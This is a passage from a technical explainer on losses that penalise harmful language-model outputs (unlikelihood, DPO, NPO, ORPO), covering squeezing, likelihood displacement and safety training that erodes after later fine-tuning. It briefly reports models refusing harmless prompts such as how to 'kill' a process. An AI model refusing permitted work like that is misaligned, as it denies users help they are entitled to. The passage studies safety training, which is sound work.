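The formula also works in reverse, so a model's probabilities reveal the reward for which it would be optimal: $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed that annotators prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The prompt term cancels in the difference, leaving a loss that needs no separate reward model:

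$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,\bigl[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\bigr]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference.

A gradient step moves the weights along

$$\beta\, \sigma(-u)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

The second term in the brackets is gradient ascent on the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ weakens this ascent as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more than the reference did. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

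At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so $u = 0$ and the factor is one half for every pair. A rejected answer that was already extremely rare gets the same factor as a common one, because the factor depends only on how the model has changed since the start.

For the two-outcome model, let $m_0$ be the reference's logit gap. Then $u = \beta(m - m_0)$, and

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2\beta}{1 + e^{\beta(m - m_0)}}$$

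Late in training, the ratio of harmful to good probability is about

$$\frac{h}{1-h} \approx e^{-m_0}\,(2\beta^2 t)^{-1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives both answers equal probability, this is exactly the SFT curve. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the exponent is −10, so doubling the training time eventually cuts the ratio by a factor of about 1,000. When $\beta$ is smaller, each change in the logits affects the loss less, so the gap has to grow much further before the factor $\sigma(-u)$ slows training.

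The table gives the training time (steps times learning rate) needed to reach each harmful probability from an even start.

| Harmful probability | SFT, unlikelihood or CRINGE | Gradient ascent | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 2.8 | 52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 502 | 4.0 | 84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,004 | 5.1 | 122 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,006 | 7.4 | 218 |

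DPO starts slowly because $\beta$ multiplies its gradient, but a higher learning rate can compensate. When the bad completion's probability has fallen to one in a million, the gap between the good and bad completions is still growing at 40% of its initial speed. These times assume plain gradient descent. As with SFT, Adam can turn tiny gradients into large steps, which would narrow the differences between the columns.

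Mislabelled pairs keep DPO from driving the harmful probability to zero. If annotators choose the harmful answer in a share $q$ of the pairs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(u) = 1 - q$, which leaves a harmful-to-good ratio of $e^{-m_0}\,(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$. If the two answers start out equally likely and 5% of pairs are mislabelled, the harmful probability ends at 5% for $\beta = 1$ but about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ for $\beta = 0.1$. The second figure is so low because a small $\beta$ ties the model only weakly to its reference, and a real model with shared weights is unlikely to reach it.

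Zhang and colleagues used the same restraint to tame gradient ascent. Their loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the chosen answer removed, so it needs only bad answers and a reference:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and as $\beta$ approaches zero its gradient becomes that of gradient ascent. For a logistic classifier with nearly unrelated inputs, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, $t$, while NPO moves them in proportion to $\log t$. Probability decays exponentially when the logit gap grows linearly, and as a power law when the gap grows logarithmically, so their theorem agrees with the two-outcome model. In that model, the probability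 late in training falls as $t^{-1/\beta}$ under both NPO and DPO.

### ORPO

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) after seeing rejected answers become more likely during SFT on chosen ones. It combines SFT and a penalty in one stage and needs pairs but no reference model:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

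$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities rather than their product, so long answers don't automatically have negligible odds. The penalty's gradient has a factor that shrinks as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's, much like the one in DPO. The penalty also divides each answer's gradient by $1 - P(y)$. The resulting factor, $1/(1-P(y))$, is largest when $P(y)$ is close to 1, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the answer is unlikely.

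In the two-outcome model, the odds term widens the logit gap at a rate of only about $4h^2$, compared with $2h$ for SFT. By itself it would reduce $h$ as $1/\sqrt{8t}$, more slowly than any other loss here. In the full loss, the SFT term dominates once $h$ is small, so $h$ falls as $1/(2t)$, as it does with SFT alone.

Averaging over tokens changes this for long answers. Suppose a rejected answer has 200 tokens, the first with a probability of one in a million and the rest with a probability of one half each. Its $P$ is about 0.47. If the chosen answer's $P$ is 0.5, the odds term lowers the first token's logit by about $0.004\eta$ before it is multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, and even at 0.1 the push is hundreds of times what unlikelihood gives that token. In a repeat of their pilot experiment with the penalty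 added at $\lambda = 1$, the rejected answers' log-probability fell, while the chosen answers' rose about as much as it had without the penalty.

### Once a harmful answer has begun

A harmful answer can be extremely unlikely as a whole even though most of its tokens are easy to predict. The 200-token answer above has a total probability of about $10^{-66}$. A penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on that total would have no measurable effect, because its gradient is proportional to the total. Token-level unlikelihood instead penalises each token of the harmful answer given the tokens before it. This barely changes the first token's logit, but it lowers the logit of each of the other 199 tokens by $0.5\eta$.

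This trains the model in a situation that it almost never enters by itself and that ordinary refusal data leave out. In the earlier example, a model opened its answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 draws, and 90% of those answers were harmful, for an overall rate of 9 in 100,000. If the penalty cut the 90% to 9%, the overall rate would fall to 9 in a million, even with the opening as common as before. But the model would have to switch to something harmless, and the penalty only discourages one particular wording.

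The losses also differ in which tokens of an answer they affect most. For a token with a probability of 0.99, unlikelihood lowers the logit by $0.99\eta$, while gradient ascent lowers it by only $0.01\eta$. DPO's negative term has the same $1-p$ factor as gradient ascent. Gradient ascent and DPO therefore act mainly on the surprising tokens of a bad answer, often at the start, while unlikelihood acts mainly on the predictable tokens that follow. Lyu and colleagues derived their result about small gradients late in an answer for SFT and DPO. It doesn't apply to unlikelihood, because the slope of $-\log(1-p)$ becomes steeper at the same rate as the softmax flattens.

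Data augmentation can also train the later positions, without penalties. Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed it as one of two remedies in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using examples in which a harmful opening leads into a refusal. These examples can be positive-only as long as the loss skips the opening.

### Bad answers that nobody supplied

The gradient of a penalty comes only from the bad examples in the training set. Other harmful answers become rarer only through the shared weights or the good examples trained alongside. Ren's account of SFT applies with the signs reversed, so answers that the model treats as similar to the penalised one also become less likely, while normalisation makes all others more likely. Whether a harmful answer outside the training set becomes rarer depends on which effect is stronger. He and Glass (2019) anticipated this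 problem and tested their models on a separate list of malicious replies.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, argue that a plain likelihood penalty is badly suited to penalising harmful answers. They set the chosen answer's odds in ORPO's penalty to 1, which leaves $-\log(1 - Q)$, where $Q$ is the harmful answer's probability. This is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole answer. It treats every other answer as equally acceptable, including those with the same meaning as the harmful one.

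Suppose the next token is a harmful word with probability 60%, its synonym with 30% and the start of a refusal with 10%. Removing the first word while keeping the ratio of the other two raises the synonym to 75%, so the probability of harm falls only from 90% to 75%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) says gradient ascent has the same weakness because it preserves such ratios. If the logits can move freely, gradient ascent does even worse, because it raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which favours the synonym over the refusal.

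In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a small Llama model forget facts about invented authors, one of whom wrote her books in English. The metric for the original answer's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but under greedy decoding the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

To include similar meanings in the penalty, Lu and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. This is the least total cost of turning one probability distribution into another, where moving probability between tokens costs more if their embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the model) are further apart. The exact distance is expensive to compute, so at each position of a harmful answer the loss uses

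$$L = -\left\lVert e(y_t) - \sum_{w} Q(w)\, e(w) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $e(w)$ is the embedding of token $w$, scaled to length 1, $Q(w)$ is its predicted probability, and $y_t$ is the harmful token. The loss falls when probability moves from the harmful token to unrelated words, but it barely falls when probability moves to a synonym, because the distance hardly changes. Lu and colleagues prove that the earth mover's distance is at least this squared distance divided by twice the square of the vocabulary size, which is about two billion for 32,000 tokens. Jensen's inequality gives a much tighter lower bound, half the squared distance, so the loss is better justified than their proof suggests.

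One experiment compared a likelihood penalty with a semantic loss by mixing harmful answers into 20,000 ordinary training examples and testing the models on 518 toxic prompts. With 1,000 harmful answers, Llama 7B and 13B each gave at most three harmful responses under either penalty. With only 100, the 7B model gave 55 and the 13B model gave 74 under the likelihood penalty, compared with 5 and 6 under the semantic loss. This fits the argument that models learn more from each bad example under a semantic penalty, but the two losses also have gradients of different sizes and shapes, which could explain part of the gap.

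The semantic loss covers more wordings but does not suppress rare ones more strongly. Its gradient on each token's logit is proportional to that token's probability, and in the two-outcome model the probability of the harmful answer still decays as $1/t$. Embedding similarity also identifies related words rather than related plans, so a different method of causing the same harm may share few of the penalised tokens.

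How likely a model is to give an answer after training also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares paraphrases of the same questions after training with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. Questions reworded with a modal verb gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than other paraphrases did in 67.6% of comparisons, against 41.7% for questions with changed word order. Before training, the figure for modal verbs was 77.7%, so the penalty narrowed an existing difference without removing it.

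| Loss | Data needed | Pressure on a rare bad output | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level unlikelihood | Bad tokens, from a rule or from labelled answers | Proportional to each token's probability | Hardly affects a rare opening |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | The model's own text and a rule that marks bad tokens | The same, but only on text the model produces | Rare faults seldom appear in the samples |
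| CRINGE | Bad answers; a classifier for later rounds | Nearly proportional to the token's probability | Can promote another bad token |
| Gradient ascent | Bad answers | Almost full strength at any rarity | No floor, so general ability can collapse |
| NPO | Bad answers and a reference model | Fades as the answer becomes rarer than in the reference | Rephrased answers can survive |
| DPO | Pairs and a reference model | Fades as the preference grows, however rare the answer was at first | The chosen answer can lose probability too |
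| ORPO | Pairs | Persistent on long answers, but divided by their length | The penalty can be too weak beside the SFT term |

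## Where does the probability taken from bad examples go?

When training makes one completion less likely, the lost probability goes to other completions, but a penalty on the bad completion does not determine which ones. This problem did not appear in the two-outcome model because refusal was the only alternative to the harmful answer. In a real model, the probability can also go to nonsense or to a different harmful answer.

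DPO also doesn't determine where the probability goes, because its loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer starts at 50% and the rejected one at 40%. If training lowers them to 5% and 0.04%, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 125 and the loss falls, but almost 95% of the probability is now on answers that nobody labelled. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement.

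### The squeezing effect

One step of gradient ascent on a bad output with probability $p_b$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p_b)$ and raises the logit of every other output $j$ by $\eta p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of output $j$. The table shows the result for four invented outputs with $\eta = 1$.

| Output | Before | After penalising D | After penalising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
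| B | 30% | 25.2% | 11.0% |
| C | 9.9% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

Penalising D, which was already rare, raises A's probability by 8 percentage points. D could lose only 0.1 points, so about 99% of A's gain comes from B and C, which do not appear in the loss. If the loss penalises B instead, about 90% of A's gain comes from B.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that a negative gradient always raises the probability of the most likely of the other outputs. They also found that the remaining outputs lose more probability when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalised output is already unlikely.

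A short calculation shows why. For small logit changes $\Delta z$, *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard approximation $\Delta p_i \approx p_i(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \Delta z_j)$. Inserting the gradient-ascent step gives, for every output other than the penalised one,

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i \left[\,p_i - \Bigl(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_b\Bigr)\right]$$

An output therefore gains only if its probability exceeds the threshold in the round brackets. When D is penalised, the threshold is 0.459, and only A is above it. Penalising A would make the threshold negative, so every other output would gain.

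Squeezing helps if A is a refusal, because penalising a rare harmful answer also lowers the probability of the harmful answers among B and C. But if A is harmful, as it may be on a prompt that safety training missed, the same penalty makes a harmful answer more likely.

Gradient ascent pushes hard on rare outputs, which made it fast in the two-outcome model and also causes the squeezing here. The unlikelihood loss pushes on them much more weakly, so the same step would raise A by less than a hundredth of a point. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same rich-get-richer pattern for a penalty on the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This penalty multiplies the push by $p_b$, so the push would weaken as the bad output became rare.

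### Squeezing during DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by running DPO on the small Pythia and Qwen models described earlier. Every answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones and their rephrasings. To find where the probability went, they tracked the model's most likely next token at each position along the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen under SFT. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens explains why models sometimes get stuck repeating phrases after DPO.

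Longer SFT before DPO made probability fall more steeply during DPO, which fits the theory because SFT concentrates the distribution. This is relevant to most training, which usually starts with a positive-only stage such as SFT.

But DPO also has a positive term, and on a single token the two terms largely cancel. If only the logits change, DPO raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged, so the chosen token's probability must rise. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved that likelihood displacement cannot occur in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed once the positive term is included.

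Ren later replied that the cancellation is complete only where both answers follow the same text. After the answers diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts. In a toy model that predicted each of 16 tokens from the previous one, training on random positive sequences flattened the distributions, while adding equally strong negative sequences made them more peaked. Squeezing can therefore build up over a long answer, but it doesn't explain displacement in answers of one token.

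Reinforcement learning also penalises low-scoring answers. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 10,000 mathematics questions. They measured the share of problems from the 2025 AIME, a school competition, that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share did not rise steadily with training. They attribute this to squeezing, which would make the attempts too similar. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out other causes of lost variety.

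### Weakening the push on rare answers

Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before ordinary DPO, so that the rejected answers were more likely when DPO began penalising them. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers beat the baseline's 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. For safety training, though, this method would first train the model to give the harmful answers.

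Gradient-gated DPO reduces the penalty instead. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[s - \tau]\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities, $\tau = 0.10$ sets where the gate starts to close, and $\alpha = 50$ sets how sharply it closes. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and barely changes the loss. At $s = 0.05$ it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, which leaves at least 44% of the penalty in place.

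The table gives average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's HH data, relative to the model before preference training. IPO, another preference loss, trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

| Method | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
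| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

The gate reversed the fall in the probability of chosen answers and largely avoided lowering that of unrelated answers. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not reduce the fall in chosen answers in this test. Mouiche and Bahi found that the gate raised the probability of chosen answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the fall under ordinary DPO varies a lot between models. On the same data, it lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

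The gate has a drawback for anyone trying to minimise residual harm. With it, a rejected answer's log-probability falls by 7.3 instead of the 26.4 seen under ordinary DPO, which leaves the answer roughly 190 million times more likely. It may still be far too rare to matter. Mouiche and Bahi did not test refusals or harmful prompts, and their comparisons of answer quality used 30 prompts.

The gate also depends on the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, not on the probability of the whole answer. The earlier 200-token harmful answer has a one-in-a-million opening but a geometric mean of 0.47, so the gate stays open. DPO still pushes at full strength on that rare opening, where the push matters most for a refusal-trained model.

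*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that also take images. It attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely, and finds that DPO's built-in factor often doesn't weaken their gradients enough. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in the same kind of model by constraining the two sides of the loss differently.

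### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues studied preference training in a very small case. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say with one token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

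| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants, "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

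In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. In the other rows, some of it moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement. Results were similar for base models without the SFT stage and for training with IPO.

The network turns the text so far into a vector, its hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, their unembeddings mostly cancel, and the remaining direction can favour an entirely different token.

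In an invented example with one-dimensional token vectors, "Yes" is +1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. If the embedding moves by 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the odds of "Yes" against "No" grow more than sevenfold.

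Razin and colleagues include changes to the token vectors, which the example leaves out. They prove that the preferred token's probability tends to fall faster when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's. The proof treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and covers only the immediate direction of change, so it identifies a cause but does not predict where a full training run will end.

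### When training to refuse weakens refusal

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and they treated refusals as the preferred answers. When both answers had the same label, they used a general reward model to choose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

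Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. Refusal rates on held-out test prompts fell by similar amounts.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On these pairs, DPO raised the probability of one refusal relative to the other and applied its negative gradient to an acceptable answer. The pairs resemble "No" and "Never", and much of the probability that left the refusals went to compliance. Choosing the winner at random made little difference. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases.

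The models generated these answers themselves, so the answers were not the rare, externally written texts that cause the strongest squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland's theory favours sampling rejected answers from the model, but doing so did not prevent this failure.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models. Their experiment covers only two small models and one benchmark, and it tracks refusal, which is a rougher measure than the probability of a harmful completion. But it does show that a falling preference loss isn't evidence that a model has become safer.

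### Choosing pairs and keeping a positive term

To find the troublesome pairs, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the severity.

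For the refusal data, they adjusted the scores for answer length and kept only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Less training could have made the drop smaller, but it wouldn't explain an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Training on a separate human-labelled set of clearly different answers also avoided displacement.

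Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. This term rewards the preferred answer's absolute probability, so lowering the probability of both answers now incurs a penalty. It still doesn't control which of the remaining answers gain probability.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's implicit reward, which is not normalised to account for answers outside the dataset, and adds a regulariser to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model, chosen to resist a fall in the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers.

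Filtering out similar pairs may discard useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and changes how the model trains on them. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, its method scored better than both DPO with an added SFT term and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps noisy pairs, using them as comparisons rather than as direct targets for the loss. These are reasonable objections to filtering ordinary preference data, but when both answers are refusals, the comparison contains little information about safety, so discarding it loses little.

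### Learning from penalised text

A penalty can also teach the model the text it is meant to suppress. To make a string unlikely, the model has to store something about it in its weights, and it might use that information in another context. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested this with random passwords, which a model could not have known beforehand.

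Roger first trained Pythia-160M to produce random passwords after the word "regular". Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Roger then froze half of the network and used DPO to train the model to prefer fresh random passwords over 2,560 fixed ones. In the last phase, DPO continued while Roger also trained the model to produce 95% of the penalised passwords after a different word, "reverse". The remaining 5% appeared only as penalised examples.

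After "reverse", the model gave the tokens of those held-out passwords a probability about 13% above chance, on average over eight runs. Chance is one in 26, or about 3.8%, so the probability per token was about 4.3%. A whole 16-token password was therefore about seven times more likely than chance, but its probability was still only about $1.6 \times 10^{-22}$. Roger measured the effect at its strongest point during the last phase, which biases the figure slightly upwards. Random passwords measured in the same way stayed just below chance, so the bias is unlikely to explain the result.

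The effect occurred only with the two prefixes and the frozen layers. It disappeared when the held-out share reached about 25%, and only some Pythia models showed it. The last phase explicitly trained the model to reproduce other penalised passwords, which no safety training does on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that such leakage is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

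The model already learned the information behind most harmful answers in pretraining. As Roger notes, jailbreaks probably recover that knowledge rather than anything learned from penalties. Penalised text is riskiest when it contains information new to the model, such as a leaked password or an unpatched software flaw. SFT on refusals avoids this risk as long as neither the prompts nor the refusals contain the secret. A developer using a penalty would have to remove or replace the secret before training.

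## Which kind of training removes more harm in direct comparisons?

Neither kind of training consistently removes more harm. Penalising harmful answers worked better than training on safe ones in the one closely matched test, while DPO did better than SFT in some comparisons and worse in others. Most of these studies sampled one answer per prompt for a few hundred prompts, so they can compare harmful rates of several percent, but not rates of one in 10,000.

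### The early case for negative gradients

The theory in the previous sections suggests that penalties should move probability faster than good examples alone. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim broadly. It sorted training methods by whether they use a negative gradient and whether they are on-policy, that is, whether they train on answers sampled from the current model. DPO has a negative gradient but usually learns from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO have both properties, because they sample answers, score them relative to the rest of the batch and make the low-scoring ones less likely.

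The experiments ranged from a toy problem, with ten-token answers and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, to language models trained on preference data. Methods that used on-policy sampling or negative gradients generally beat supervised training on the preferred answers. Both techniques helped a lot when the starting model seldom gave the best answers, but supervised training on a fixed dataset could do just as well when the model already gave them often.

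The rewards in these experiments measured answer length or general preference, not harm. Most chat models already refuse most dangerous requests, so by this account penalties would improve their average behaviour only slightly. But the residual harmful probability is so small that changes in it would barely affect an average reward.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which averages over good answers and so pushes the model to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses behave more like minimising the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own answers, so the model can concentrate on a few good ones.

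Reverse KL divergence also penalises rare harm more than the SFT direction does, though not enormously. Suppose the target distribution gives harmful answers a probability of one in a billion and the model gives them one in 1,000. If we group all answers as harmful or harmless, the divergence is about 0.001 nats in the SFT direction and 0.013 in the reverse direction. The thirteenfold difference is useful, but both values are so small that the model's other errors during training could obscure them.

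In the 2022 CRINGE experiments, which did measure safety, Adolphs and colleagues started from a 400-million-parameter chatbot that gave safe replies to 59.4% of toxic prompts. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, and one round of CRINGE to 94.5%. A separate check with the Perspective classifier gave the same ranking, with scores of 77.2%, 93.8% and 97.5%.

The starting model had learned only from positive examples, but comparing it with the penalised models isn't a fair test of positive-only fine-tuning. The penalised models had also trained on safe replies from labelled safety data, which the starting model had not been trained on in this stage. The experiment compares penalties with each other and does not show how much a penalty adds to training on good examples from the same data.

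Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, reported that in one phase of training, an additional wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one. This result concerns accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not harm. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect answers. They scored each option by subtracting its log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first.

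Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the right answers raised it by less than one point on average. With the full training set, the pair of models reached 81% accuracy, compared with 66% for SFT alone. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even text from an unrelated test raised accuracy to about 70%.

The second copy learned wrong answers by ordinary SFT, and the subtraction happened only when the answers were scored, so no negative gradient was involved. The combined system cannot easily generate text, so the ratio does not transfer to DPO or unlikelihood training. More relevant is the finding that training on correct answers hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The corresponding worry in safety training is a harmful answer that closely resembles an acceptable one.

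### Safe answers against penalised harmful answers

Lu and colleagues' experiments on semantic loss provide the closest matched comparison. Besides the two penalties on harmful replies, they tested a version that used SFT throughout and paired the toxic prompts with safe replies written by a stronger model. The table gives the number of harmful answers to the 518 test prompts.

| Model | Toxic training prompts | SFT on safe replies | Likelihood penalty | Semantic penalty |
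|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 7B | 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 7B | 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 7B | 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 13B | 500 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 13B | 300 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 13B | 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

Both penalties did at least slightly better than training on safe replies in every row. But a penalty isn't enough by itself, since in the last row the likelihood penalty with 100 examples left the 13B model almost as harmful as SFT did.

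The gap also depends heavily on one kind of prompt. After SFT on 100 safe replies, the 7B model gave 80 harmful answers, compared with 5 under the semantic penalty. Of those 80, 70 were responses to I-CoNa, a set of requests for hateful text. On the other three sets together, SFT left 10 harmful answers and the semantic penalty left none, a much smaller difference.

Lu and colleagues also measured how often the models refused harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. As training made the models safer, they refused more of these prompts, and this trade-off was roughly the same for SFT and the penalties. The penalties may therefore have made the models more cautious than SFT did, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

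### SFT and DPO in safety training

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report results for SFT and DPO on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. For SFT, they trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. For DPO, they trained three instruction-following models on 10,000 prompts from a safety preference dataset. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

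| Training | Model | Harmful after safety training | Harmful after further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on fixed refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| SFT on fixed refusals | Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| SFT on fixed refusals | Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| DPO | Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| DPO | Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO gives better immediate safety. That holds for Mistral and Vicuna, but Alpaca was more harmful after DPO than any of the SFT models in the table. The DPO and SFT models also had different starting models and training data, with many more safety examples for DPO. The harmful rate after DPO ranged from almost zero to two thirds, a much larger spread than any difference that could be attributed to the loss.

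The last column of the table gives the rates after a further round of SFT on 10,000 harmless instructions. The rate for the DPO-trained Mistral rose from 0.06% to 75.4%, not far below the 86.5% for the SFT-trained version. Its near-zero rate right after safety training did not predict how well the safety would last.

The wording of the good examples also made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced fixed refusals with answers that explained why the particular request was harmful, Mistral's harmful rate after SFT was 10.5% instead of 23.9%. The same change to the DPO pairs reduced Vicuna's rate from 7.6% to 3.5%. If a comparison of SFT with DPO uses poor refusals for only one of them, part of the difference in results comes from the refusals.

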